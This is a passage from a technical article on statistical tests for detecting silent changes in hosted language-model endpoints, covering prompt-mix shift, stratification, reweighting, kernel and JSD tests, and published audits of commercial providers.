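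Sorting prompts into groups makes repeats common, but with many groups, chance divergence becomes a problem again. With K groups, B symbols and n outputs in each window, the model's term averages about K(B − 1)/(4n) when nothing has changed. For 100 groups, three symbols and 1,000 outputs per window, that is 0.05 nats, more than three times the divergence caused by a tripling of refusals.

In *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) worked out how much data such a comparison needs when the output has only two possible symbols. Their method can use a group only if it contains at least four outputs. When there are already many groups, multiplying their number by ten requires more than seven times as much data, and they prove that no other method can do substantially better. In *Testing (Conditional) Mutual Information*, Seyfried,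 Sen and Tomamichel (2025) studied the model's term directly and found the same problem. Comparing outputs for a given prompt depends on repeats, which they call collisions, and uncommon prompts produce too few of them.

Replacing prompts with text embeddings doesn't avoid this, because the exact numbers in an embedding rarely repeat. In *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, Lee, Cha and Kim (2024) prove that when inputs vary continuously, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every possible model and prompt mix also has at most 5% power against every possible change. Such a test does no better than an alarm that goes off at random. This is because a sufficiently erratic model could answer two almost identical prompts in completely different ways, so any difference between the windows could be due to tiny differences in the prompts.

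A useful test therefore has to assume that the model treats similar prompts similarly. This is usually reasonable, but not always. In Garcia-Lorite and Merino's tests, merging two messages into one stopped Gemini's answers from varying.

### ProxyDrift, Microsoft's monitor of user requests

The prompt term in the chain rule is easier to measure. ProxyDrift, a request-labelling system that Levit and colleagues at Microsoft described in August 2026, measures it without letting engineers read the requests. After each session, an AI classifier inside the protected production system assigns labels, and only the labels leave that system.

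The classifier supplies 17 of the 21 dimensions, including the request's formality, subject and desired file format. The other four come straight from the request: its character count, word count, language and attached file types. Every day, the system counts how often each label and each pair of labels occurs. It then compares these counts with those for Microsoft's own test requests.

For each dimension, the distance d(P, O) between users' requests P and test requests O is the square root of JSD, scaled from 0 to 1. Levit and colleagues preferred it to total variation and several other measures because it is highly sensitive to categories that are common in one set and missing from the other.

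To give the distance a reference point, ProxyDrift keeps P fixed, randomly reassigns O's shares to different labels 50,000 times, and averages the resulting distances. The alignment score is

a(P, O) = max(0, 1 − d(P, O) / average shuffled distance)

A score of 1 means the shares are identical, and 0 means the test set matches users' requests no better than a random rearrangement of its own shares would. The overall score is an average over the dimensions, using weights chosen by experts. The software reduces the weight of a dimension that largely repeats information from earlier ones. Scores below one-third count as bad, and those of at least two-thirds count as good.

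Levit and colleagues report results for requests to create Excel files, using traffic from April 2–8, 2026:

| Test set | Overall alignment |
|---|---|
| Existing set, written by hand | 0.284 |
| Artificial requests, each dimension drawn separately | 0.897 |
| Artificial requests, preserving links between dimensions | 0.917 |

The high scores for the artificial requests are unsurprising because the software drew their labels from the same traffic it scored them against. The low score for the handwritten set is more informative to Microsoft. The Excel agent also did worse on the artificial requests. Its average accuracy rating, on a five-point scale, was 4.29 on the handwritten set and 3.71 on the artificial one, and its reliability rating was 3.85 and 3.44, respectively. A company that saw these ratings in successive months might conclude that the agent had deteriorated, even though only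 the questions had changed.

The artificial requests also looked fairly natural. An AI model asked to tell them from human requests was right 54% of the time, close to chance, and 65% of the time when given hints about what to look for. In a separate study of questions about Excel files, users seemed less satisfied with answers that depended on formulas, filters or charts, although none of the differences was significant at the usual 5% level. Engineers found that the software had been leaving out some of this information before passing the file to the model. Restoring it fixed one to three of the five failures they sampled in each category.

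### What ProxyDrift's baseline tests

The permutation test that sets an alarm threshold moves outputs between windows. ProxyDrift instead moves whole shares between labels, as if 70% of users had asked for presentations and 15% for spreadsheets when the actual shares were the reverse. This shows whether the test set's weight is on roughly the right labels, but not whether the remaining mismatch is larger than chance would produce.

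In the example where refusals tripled, ProxyDrift's distance between the two weeks is 0.146. The average distance over all rearrangements of the second week's shares is 0.457, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.146/0.457, or 0.68, which counts as good. The score is the same whether each window has 50 outputs, when the shift could easily be chance, or 1,000, when it certainly isn't.

The score works for finding test sets that don't resemble real use, but it has no false-alarm rate. ProxyDrift also labels only requests, so it estimates only the prompt term of the chain rule. Levit and colleagues leave the product's generated documents to future work. If the system labelled outputs too, its existing counts of label pairs would show, for example, how often the model refuses each type of request.

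### Comparing within groups of similar prompts

Stratification means comparing outputs separately within groups of similar prompts. In the example where only the users change, the refusal rate stays at 20% for medical prompts and 2% for coding prompts, so neither comparison raises alarms more often than the usual false-alarm rate. When users and the model change together, the comparison within the medical group shows the jump in refusals from 20% to 74%. Like splitting traffic by region, stratification also keeps unaffected prompts from diluting a change that is limited to one group.

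A permutation test can combine the groups by shuffling outputs between windows only within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (Chen, Hore and Barber, 2026) analyses this method and lets the groups depend on the prompts the monitor receives. Prompts in smaller groups are more alike, but there are fewer outputs to compare. The paper shows that even groups of two lose only a constant factor in power if the model's responses vary smoothly with the prompt. A monitor could therefore pair each prompt with its nearest neighbour. Pairs from a single window contribute nothing, which accounts for part of the loss.

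The method assumes that the mix of prompts in each group stays the same or that the model treats them all alike. Suppose the model refuses half of all questions about drug doses and 10% of other medical questions. If dose questions grow from a quarter to half of the medical group, the group's refusal rate rises from 20% to 30% even though the model has not changed.

Labelling errors cause a similar problem. Suppose a classifier puts 10% of coding prompts in the medical group and 10% of medical prompts in the coding group. When the mix of coding to medical prompts moves from 90/10 to 60/40, refusals in the group labelled medical rise from 11% to 17%, because half of that group's prompts were about coding before the shift. Errors of this size are realistic. In the ChatGPT study by Karnam and colleagues, the automatic topic labels matched the human ones only 70% of the time. The classifier should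 also read only the prompt. If it reads the answer as well, a change in the model can move prompts from one group to another.

### Reweighting to a standard mix

A company can calculate what the overall shares would have been with a standard prompt mix instead of reporting each group separately. If that mix is 75% coding and 25% medical prompts, the refusal rate is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 6.5% in both weeks. National statistics offices use a similar method to adjust death rates for age.

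The method also works without groups. Lee and colleagues describe a version that weights each output by a density ratio, which is how common its prompt is in one window divided by how common it is in the other. A classifier can estimate this ratio by learning to predict which window a prompt came from. If the windows are the same size and the classifier gives a prompt a 75% probability of coming from the first, the prompt is about three times as common there. A poor estimate can make an unchanged model appear to have changed, or hide a real change.

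Large weights make the result noisy. To turn a 90/10 mix of coding and medical outputs into 60/40, the monitor has to give each medical output a weight of 4 and each coding output a weight of 2/3. By a standard approximation, 1,000 outputs weighted this way contain as much information as 500 unweighted ones. If the original mix were 99/1, each medical output would need a weight of 40, and the 1,000 outputs would contain only as much information as about 60 unweighted ones.

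No weight can help with a prompt type that is missing from one window. If customers start asking about a product launched last week, the old log contains nothing to compare. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, deal with this by making the comparison on a mix that both periods share:

s(z) ∝ a_1(z) a_2(z) / (a_1(z) + a_2(z))

For the 90/10 and 60/40 weeks, this gives 82% coding and 18% medical prompts. A prompt type that occurs in only one week gets no weight. For small changes in the model, the last term of the chain rule weights prompts the same way. Cai and colleagues report the effects of moving from each period's own mix to the shared one as separate terms, so the analysis still includes the new prompts, although they can't be used to tell whether the model has changed.

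A single reweighted rate can also hide opposite changes in different groups. If refusals rose on medical prompts and fell on coding prompts, the standardised rate could stay the same, so it's worth keeping the results for each group as well.

### Running an older version in parallel

Another remedy is to send live prompts to a control as well, a second model that should not have changed, such as a dated snapshot from the same provider or an open-weight model on the company's own server. Both models receive the same prompts in the same week, so the comparison still works when users bring new topics, and the company doesn't need to classify anything. If refusals rise from 3.8% to 9.2% on both the monitored endpoint and an initially identical control, the users are the likely cause.

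The control should start out as the same model as the one being monitored. Suppose the company uses a different model that refuses 1% of coding prompts and 10% of medical ones. When the mix of coding and medical prompts moves from 90/10 to 60/40, the control's refusal rate rises from 1.9% to 4.6%. The gap between the two models grows from 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points, although neither model has changed. A company whose only control is a different model still needs to stratify or reweight by prompt type.

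A dated snapshot can also fail as a control. In *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for testing which brands chatbots recommend, Żatuchin warns that a provider can alter batching, quantisation, safety layers or routing without changing a snapshot's version. If the provider puts a new safety filter in front of both the snapshot and the monitored model, they start refusing the same prompts, the gap between them stays the same, and the monitor does not detect the change. An open-weight model on the company's own server avoids this risk, but it rarely matches the hosted model.

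Copying all traffic to the second model roughly doubles the bill, but copying a random tenth adds only about a tenth. The company also needs permission to send users' prompts to the second model. Providers eventually retire old snapshots, which ends the comparison. In long conversations, the control has to continue from the monitored model's replies, so it doesn't show how the whole conversation would have gone with the old version.

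### What a fixed prompt set leaves out

If the monitor sends the same fixed list of prompts at every check, the prompts' term in the chain rule is zero. Any divergence beyond chance must then come from the endpoint or from something else that changed between checks, such as the rule that assigns symbols. Chauvin and colleagues use fixed prompts in their log-probability tests for this reason.

Asking the same questions each week also removes much of the noise, which makes a change in the model easier to detect. In one of the brand studies that Żatuchin reanalysed, the variance in the number of brands per answer was 0.17 to 0.31 times the mean when a model answered one question repeatedly, and 1.40 to 1.54 times the mean across answers to different questions. Most of the variation in this measure therefore came from the questions.

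However, the results apply only to prompts like those on the list. A hundred coding questions would not detect a new refusal policy for medical questions. Even a random sample of users' prompts can miss a narrow change. If an update affects 1% of prompts, a list of 100 random ones has a 37% chance of containing none of them. With 300, the chance falls to 5%, but the change would still have to be large enough to notice in just a few answers.

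Some behaviour depends on more than the wording of a prompt. The Claude Code bug of March 2026 affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a list of single questions could not have triggered it. A short list also can't easily cover behaviour in long conversations, with large attached files or after several uses of a tool. A provider that recognised the test prompts could treat them differently from ordinary traffic, though sending them at irregular times from ordinary accounts makes them harder to recognise.

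A fixed list of prompts also becomes less representative as users change, as with Microsoft's handwritten test set, which had an alignment score of 0.284. A company that replaces its list has to start a new series of measurements, because answers to the old and new prompts aren't comparable. It can link the two series by sending both lists to the model for a few weeks, during which any difference between the two sets of answers comes from the prompts.

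Live traffic can cover some of these gaps. If refusals rise among medical users but not on the fixed list, the company can add some of the newly refused prompts to the list. It can compare the answers with the old model's only if a snapshot is still available or the log contains very similar prompts from earlier.

### When a change in the model changes the prompts

All these remedies assume that the prompt mix doesn't depend on the model, but users react to the answers they get. If a model starts refusing medical questions, some people will rephrase them and others will stop asking, so a change in the model shows up partly as a change in the prompts.

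*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 1,893 people each had at least ten tries at reproducing a picture with an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL-E 2 or the more capable DALL-E 3 without telling them which they had. The DALL-E 3 group came closer to the target. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 group's prompts through DALL-E 3, they got 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from the different prompts people wrote once they saw what the better model could do.

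Replaying a fixed set of old prompts would therefore have captured about half of the effect here. Stratification or reweighting would count the other half as a change in users, although the model caused it. The chain rule correctly divides the divergence between prompts and responses, but it can't show what caused the prompts to change. The experiment used images and lasted under half an hour, so the proportions may be very different for a chatbot over several months.

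Chatbots also influence the next prompt directly, by ending an answer with a question or an offer of further help. Karnam and colleagues found that the share of conversations where the user followed at least one such suggestion rose from about 11% to almost 50% over the period they studied, most noticeably after the release of GPT-4o. Longer conversations may explain part of this rise, since they contain more suggestions to follow. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (2026) addresses this kind of feedback by measuring the whole chain of prompt, response and next prompt. This captures changes in the interaction but doesn't identify whether the user or the model started them. A monitor can reduce the effect of feedback by analysing only the first message of each conversation, although users' past experience influences that message too.

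The text a user types is often only part of what the model receives. The software may add the date, notes from earlier conversations, search results or passages from the company's documents. A model given today's date should answer "How many days are left until the end of the year?" differently every day. Search results can change an answer within hours, and accumulated notes make the model respond differently to an old account than to a new one. The added text also makes prompts longer, and *Evaluation Blindness* lists loss of quality in long contexts as a separate cause of drift, alongside silent updates and changing users.

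How to interpret an alarm depends on who adds the text. If the company's own software adds it, the company can log the full input and treat it as part of the prompt. If the provider adds it without showing the company, a change in that text is a silent change to the endpoint. The DALL-E 3 API in the image experiment is an example, since by default it had GPT-4 rewrite each prompt before generating an image. The researchers left this rewriting on for a third group, and it removed 58% of the improvement over DALL-E 2.

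For a fixed prompt set, the company can use an account with no history, turn off memory and search, and state a date in each prompt. These settings make two checks easier to compare, but the checks will miss faults in memory and search. A company whose product relies on those features needs a second prompt set with them turned on, and should expect that set's answers to change more often even when the model has not changed.

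## Comparing whole responses on fixed prompts

Fixing the prompt set makes the prompts' term in the chain rule zero, leaving the divergence between the old and new answers to each prompt, averaged over the prompts. Pooling the answers across prompts before computing the divergence can hide a change. If refusals fall from 90% to 10% on one prompt and rise from 10% to 90% on another, the pooled refusal rate stays at 50%. The pooled JSD is therefore zero, but the average of the two separate JSDs is 0.368 nats.

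Fixed prompts also let a monitor compare the wording of answers directly, because two answers to the same question usually have a lot in common. Several groups have built tests this way, but none also ran a JSD test on labelled outputs, so any judgement about how JSD would compare is an inference from the formulas and the published results.

### The Hamming kernel

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) use a kernel distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the similarity of answers within each window with their similarity between windows. Of the several similarity measures they tried, the Hamming kernel, one of the simplest, worked best. It counts the positions where two answers have the same token, after the shorter answer is padded with a special token.

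If each word is a token, "take it before meals" and "take it after meals" match in three of four positions. But "please take it before meals" and "take it before meals" match in none, because the extra word shifts every other word by one position. The kernel is therefore very sensitive to how an answer begins.

Now suppose an endpoint used to answer "take it before meals" half the time and "take it before food" the other half, and after an update it says "after" instead of "before". Two old answers match in four positions if they are identical and three if they aren't, or 3.5 on average. The same is true of two new answers. An old answer and a new one match in 2.5 positions on average, so

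MMD = 3.5 + 3.5 − 2 × 2.5 = 2

Dividing by the length of four, so that every text has a similarity of 1 with itself, gives 0.5.

There is another way to get the 2. An appendix by Gao and colleagues shows that the Hamming kernel uses only the share of each token at each position. If P_i(v) and Q_i(v) are the old and new shares of token v at position i, then

MMD = Σ_i Σ_v [P_i(v) − Q_i(v)]²

In the example, only the third position changed. The share of "before" fell from 1 to 0 and the share of "after" rose from 0 to 1, so the squares of the two changes add up to 2.

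The Hamming test therefore amounts to counting symbols, with a separate alphabet for each position. At each position it computes four times D_2, the alternative to JSD that Gerlach and colleagues proposed for vocabularies with many rare words. This probably explains much of its success with small samples, because rare tokens add little noise to a sum of squares. JSD on the same counts would give more weight to new and rare tokens, but would also produce more divergence by chance.

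The test compares each position separately, so it ignores which tokens occur together. If a model went from answering "yes, safe" and "no, unsafe" equally often to answering "yes, unsafe" and "no, safe" equally often, the MMD would stay at zero. A JSD test that treated each complete answer as one symbol would give the maximum, 0.693 nats.

### How well the test detects changes

In the main simulations, the test compared about 250 answers from each of two models, or ten per prompt. Each of the 25 prompts asked for a continuation of a snippet from Wikipedia in one of five languages, and the answers ran to at most 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues set the false-alarm rate to 5% and repeated everything with ten sets of prompts. The median power was 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. (A watermark subtly favours certain tokens so that the provider can later recognise its own text.)

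The values behind that median vary very widely. The table gives the power for five of the models Gao and colleagues tested, with the false-alarm rate in the last column.

| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% | 4% |
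| Gemma-2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% | 6% |

For Gemma-2 9B, the test was no more likely to flag 8-bit weights than an unchanged model. Detection also depended on the language of the prompts. In one comparison, the test's power to detect 8-bit weights was 100% with only French or only Spanish snippets and 11% with only English ones. A company whose customers write in several languages should therefore test in all of them.

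Other changes were easier to detect. After one pass of fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on 1,000 code samples, the test's power was above 50% even on the unrelated Wikipedia prompts. Its power was at least 97% when the temperature changed from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, 100% for swaps to a model from another family, and 53% to 100% for swaps between Llama models.

The tests for these swaps compared characters instead of tokens, because different models split text into tokens differently. Comparing characters makes the test weaker. Its power to detect 8-bit weights in Llama-3 8B dropped from 79% to 30%, though using five times as many answers raised it to 96%.

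Gao and colleagues came closest to a symbolised comparison with tests that treat each distinct answer as its own symbol. On the mixed-language Wikipedia prompts, one such test had 5% power to detect 4-bit weights, compared with 93% for the Hamming kernel. On coding problems, where answers repeat more often, the figures were 77% and 100%. But the Hamming kernel was slow to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit weights, whereas other tests detected it every time with enough samples.

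A small set of labels would get around the problem that whole answers never repeat, but it would detect quantisation poorly. Most 8-bit models still answer sensibly, so the shares of "full answer" and "refusal" would stay roughly the same. Labels would work better when quantisation breaks the model. Some of the published answers from 8-bit Llama-3 70B, for example, contain strings of stray "ed"s. If a monitor had a symbol for garbled text and that symbol's share rose from zero to 5%, the JSD would be 0.018 nats. With 250 answers in each window, that is more than four times the 5% significance threshold for two symbols, and an engineer would know at once what had gone wrong.

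### A survey of commercial endpoints

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints that nine companies ran for four Llama models in summer 2024. Meta publishes the weights of these models, so the researchers could run them with 32-bit and 16-bit weights and use the two sets of outputs as references. They counted an endpoint as different only if it differed from both. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1%, repeated each test ten times, and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repeats raised an alarm.

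The test flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints: all four from Perplexity, all four from Amazon Bedrock, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its answers to the same prompt were unusually alike, which suggests that Perplexity was reusing stored answers or mishandling the temperature setting. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

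Passing was weak evidence that an endpoint was using the original weights. When Gao and colleagues ran the same procedure on 8-bit versions of the two smaller models, it flagged them at most 12% of the time. It always flagged 4-bit versions. Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed on every model they offered, but any of them could have been serving 8-bit versions of the smaller models. (Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, which the paper discloses.)

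A flagged endpoint wasn't necessarily worse. On a set of coding problems, Fireworks' flagged version of Llama-3.1 8B scored 68%, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference, while Groq's flagged version scored only 26%. These scores are hard to interpret because the 16-bit reference, which the researchers counted as legitimate, scored 39%. Labelling each answer "correct" or "wrong" and computing the JSD between the labels would have been more useful to a company that wants working code, but this method requires problems with known answers and wouldn't have detected Fireworks' change.

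The survey compared endpoints with public weights at one point in time. To look for silent changes in a closed model, a company would need to use the endpoint's own earlier answers as the reference. Gao and colleagues suggested this but didn't try it. Chauvin and colleagues later scored the test on TinyChange, a benchmark of small changes to models.

### Testing length, sentiment and other features

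*You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) reduces each answer to a few measurements instead of comparing its tokens. These include the number of words, the share of long words, the variety of vocabulary, and a sentiment score from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the old and new distributions of each measurement.

The test finds the value at which the cumulative shares differ most. In the earlier example with five length bins, each bin held 20% of outputs at first and later held 28%, 24%, 20%, 16% and 12%. The cumulative shares went from 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% to 28%, 52%, 72% and 88%. The largest gap is 12 percentage points, so the test statistic is 0.12. With real lengths, the test checks every value and doesn't need bins.

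Dima and colleagues used 44 short prompts asking for fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They collected 22,000 texts from each of five OpenAI models, ranging from the small text-ada-001 to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, all of which were old by 2025. With 8,800 texts per model, word count and sentiment distinguished every pair of models. Readability and the number of common verbs failed to distinguish some pairs.

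The researchers also measured what share of the texts must come from a new model for the test to detect the change. They mixed texts from text-davinci-003 with texts from its replacement, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and compared sets whose mixtures differed by a fixed percentage. The table shows how often the word-count test detected the difference.

| Texts per set | 4 points | 3 points | 2 points | 1 point |
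|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 100% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 22,000 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 0% |

Doubling the number of texts lowered the limit from about three points to about two. This roughly matches the 1/s² rule for partial rollouts, under which detecting a share two-thirds as large should take 2.25 times as much data.

The limits themselves are less trustworthy. Statistical power normally rises gradually, and a test at the 5% level should raise an alarm about 5% of the time even with no difference. Here the detection rate jumped from 0% to 97%, and at one point about 100 comparisons raised no alarms. The two sets in each comparison probably shared most of their texts, which would have removed most of the ordinary sampling noise. The replacement model also wrote texts about 2.7 times as long as its predecessor's, which made the change unusually easy to detect from word count. A new version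 that wrote answers of similar length would be much harder to detect this way.

In the last experiment, Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write three sets of 3,000 book reviews. The first set used the normal system prompt. For the second, they added a line telling the model to ignore the statement that it was the darkest and saddest language model ever. The third used the same line with "brightest and happiest" instead. Individual reviews looked normal, but the sentiment test distinguished all three sets, with p-values of 0.003 or less.

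The average sentiment was 0.58 with the normal prompt, 0.42 with the sad line and 0.48 with the happy one. Both lines made the reviews less positive on average, which a p-value alone wouldn't have shown. The experiment didn't test a neutral extra line, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the emotional wording.

JSD on binned lengths would be a close substitute for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is convenient for broad shifts because it needs no bins and counts small movements that binning would hide, but it is weak at detecting a few extreme outputs. Suppose 2% of answers run to thousands of words, when none did before. The largest gap between the cumulative distributions is 0.02, far below the 5% threshold of 0.061 for two windows of 1,000 outputs. If the monitor had five ordinary length bins and one for extremely long answers, the JSD would be 0.0070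 nats, well above its threshold of 0.0028. JSD also works for labels with no natural order, such as topics or languages.

### Stability Monitor

Stability Monitor, from the company Project VAIL, comes closest to what a company watching an endpoint needs, because it runs continuously. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) describe how it sends a fixed set of prompts every few hours, repeating each one, for a total of 800 requests. They call the result a fingerprint. The monitor keeps only the first token of each answer and turns it into an embedding.

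The monitor computes the energy distance between the old and new embeddings for each prompt and adds up the distances. It then calculates a p-value for each new fingerprint using a permutation test that shuffles the embeddings separately for each prompt.

Energy distance is closely related to the Hamming kernel. If every pair of different tokens were exactly 1 unit apart, the energy distance between shares p and q would be

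2(1 − Σ_i p_i q_i) − (1 − Σ_i p_i²) − (1 − Σ_i q_i²) = Σ_i (p_i − q_i)²

This is the Hamming MMD for the first position. Embeddings change the distances so that a switch between similar openings counts for less than a switch between very different ones.

The monitor then combines the p-values over time by converting them into e-values, which work like the bets in the betting tests. An e-value averages at most 1 when nothing has changed, so a large one is evidence of a change. One standard conversion, e = 1/(2√p), turns a p-value of 0.01 into 5 and a p-value of 0.5 into 0.71. If each bet is fair given everything that came before, the monitor can multiply the e-values, so two p-values of 0.01 in a row give 25. When the product passes a limit, the monitor records a change and uses the latest fingerprint as its new baseline.

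Leshin and colleagues don't say which conversion or limit they use. This matters because every p-value comes from comparing a new fingerprint with the same baseline. If the baseline happened to be unusual, the later p-values would all tend to be low, and multiplying them would overstate the evidence.

To validate the system, Leshin and colleagues ran models on their own server, took a fingerprint every hour, and made five kinds of change:

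- replacing a Qwen model with a Llama model
- upgrading from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Qwen3-0.6B
- switching from one inference program to another
- quantising Qwen2.5-14B from 16 to 8 bits
- lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6

The monitor detected the first four changes at the next fingerprint. The temperature change took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect. The monitor raised no false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many hours of unchanged operation this covers, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

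In November 2025, the monitor detected no changes in the open-weight model Kimi-K2-0905-Instruct on the commercial endpoint of its creator, Moonshot, but almost every fingerprint of the same model from DeepInfra triggered an alarm. DeepInfra is more likely to have sent requests to a varying mixture of machines than to have updated the model every few hours. A test that shuffles individual answers can produce false alarms when the mixture varies.

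In December 2025, the monitor flagged the provider Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware supplier after a machine failed. Providers rarely confirm what caused an outside monitor's alarm. Parasail was presumably still serving the same weights, so silent changes can include changes to hardware as well as to the model itself.

JSD on the first tokens would need the same 800 requests, and its results would be easier to interpret. A tester could report that answers to one prompt now begin with "I" 30% of the time instead of 5%, whereas a total energy distance doesn't identify the prompt or the word. JSD would ignore how similar the openings are, so a harmless switch from "Sure" to "Certainly" would count as much as a switch from "Sure" to "Sorry". Labelling the whole answer would cost more, but it could detect a missing warning in the last sentence. A first-token test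 can detect that only if the opening changes too.

### Tests that failed

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether methods like these would catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model and tries to hide it. They first trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantised version, using 10,000 answers from each. Across four models, two kinds of quantisation and four classifiers, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. Earlier work with the same kind of classifier had reached about 98% accuracy in telling different models apart and 80% for large and small models in one family.

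A change can be detectable even when single answers can't be reliably identified. Suppose a classifier were right 51% of the time, labelling 51% of the new answers and 49% of the old ones as "quantised". Using its label as the symbol gives a JSD of 0.0002 nats, which a test could detect 80% of the time with about 9,800 answers per window. A symbolised test can therefore use a very weak classifier, but only with a lot of data. Training the classifier also requires example answers from the changed model, and a company watching for an unknown update doesn't have any.

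Asking models to identify themselves also failed. Cai, Shi and colleagues asked each model such questions 500 times. The answers gave the family and the developer, but fewer than 5% correctly gave details such as the number of parameters. A system prompt that told other models they were Llama made this method much less accurate. Even without deception, the method would miss many real updates. For example, when Together AI redirected requests from Mistral-7B to Ministral-3-14B, the answer "I was made by Mistral" would have remained correct.

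Model Equality Testing did little better at detecting quantisation in the smaller models, where its power stayed below 20%. This agrees with the 6% and 8% that Gao and colleagues found for Gemma-2 9B and Llama-3.1 8B, though not with their 79% for Llama-3 8B. It detected quantisation in larger models, but lost its power when Cai, Shi and colleagues mixed in answers from the original model so that only a fifth came from the quantised version.

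The MMD shrinks with the square of the share of requests that reach the changed model, as JSD does for small shifts. If a fifth of requests reach the changed model, the MMD is only 4% of its full value. JSD shrinks more slowly when the update produces a symbol that never occurred before, such as one for garbled text. A symbolised test may therefore detect that kind of partial rollout better, provided its symbol set already includes a symbol for the new output.

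A dishonest provider can defeat any test that uses a fixed, public list of prompts by recognising those prompts and sending only them to the genuine model. Measuring JSD on ordinary customer traffic avoids this, but changes in the mix of prompts can then affect the result too.

### Prompts with a short list of answers

Another approach is to choose prompts that produce symbols directly. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask a model to pick from a short list of options, such as numbers, letters or colours. Each model consistently picks some options more often than others, and these preferred options differ from one model to the next. The test is meant for relays, which resell access to other companies' models.

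The method uses five prompts and counts how often each option comes up, with an extra category for invalid answers. The reference contains 1,000 answers to each prompt from the model's official endpoint, or from the researchers' own server for two open-weight models. Each audit then collects 50 answers per prompt, 250 in total. A chi-squared test compares the counts for each prompt, and a formula combines the five p-values so that one very small value can dominate. This helps when the models' answers differ detectably on only one or two of the prompts.

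Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. The average p-value was below 0.005 for every pair, even for models in the same family. In a closer study of four models, an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents, and the test was right more than 99.5% of the time. This accuracy is weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because only one in 16 of the comparisons involved an unchanged model. The test could raise a false alarm in 8% of those and still be right 99.5% of the time overall.

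This is good evidence that small alphabets can work on current models. The chi-squared statistic is nearly proportional to the length-weighted JSD when the differences are small, so using JSD instead would probably change little. *One Token Is Enough* (Brückner, 2026) uses JSD on single-token answers from 165 models. The rates of false alarms and missed substitutions were both 10.6% with about 120 requests, and both 7.3% with the full set of prompts. A monitor that ran the larger test every day would raise about 27 false alarms a year.

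Both studies compared different models, not small updates to one model. But Miao and colleagues also kept the model the same and changed its settings in up to 26 ways. Small changes, such as a neutral system prompt or a shorter output limit, went unnoticed at least 69% of the time with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some small changes often triggered alarms with the other three models. Asking for direct answers, lowercase text or a particular format made the test reject DeepSeek's model at least 99% of the time. These are false alarms for someone checking whether a relay serves the advertised model, but a company worried about silent changes would want to detect a new hidden system prompt.

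A monitor with reference counts for both models can also estimate the size of a partial substitution by finding the mixture that best fits the new answers. In simulations with an even mixture, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. The Hamming test gives only a distance, which could come from a small change to every answer or a large change to a few.

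The drawback of these prompts is that customers rarely use a hosted model to pick colours or numbers. An alarm would show that something had changed, but not whether the change affected refusals, accuracy or missing warnings. Labelling answers to realistic questions takes longer to detect a change and needs more data, but it measures the behaviour that customers will notice.

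## Comparing first tokens and log-probabilities on fixed prompts

A prompt that asks for a colour or a number keeps the answer short enough to serve as a symbol. A monitor can use any prompt this way by reading only the first token of the answer. The model picks that token from a fixed, finite vocabulary, so the monitor doesn't need to cluster answers or use a judge model that could change. The request is also very cheap because the endpoint generates only one token.

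A single token reveals little about an answer, so a test that relies on one needs another way to detect small changes. It can use the log-probabilities returned with the token, or prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to produce either of two tokens. Chauvin and colleagues developed a test of each kind and ran both on live endpoints.

### Log-probability tracking

Some endpoints return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text, and these are far more informative than the token itself. Suppose an update raises the probability that an answer starts with "Hello" from 50% to 52%. A monitor that counts first tokens needs about 9,800 answers each from before and after the update to detect this change 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. The same update raises the log-probability of "Hello" by 0.039. If server noise gives the log-probability readings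 a standard deviation of 0.05, about 26 readings before and 26 after are enough to detect the change at the same rates.

Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x" again and again, and ask for one token of output each time. They average each token's log-probability over the old readings (a_i) and the new ones (b_i). The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all K tokens that appeared:

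S = (1/K) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.40, −1.50 and −3.00 before and −0.45, −1.35 and −3.40 after. The absolute differences are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40, so S, their mean, is 0.20. Endpoints list only their top few tokens, so a token can be missing from some readings. The test gives a missing token the lowest log-probability listed in that reading, since its true value can't be higher. A permutation test that shuffles whole readings gives the p-value.

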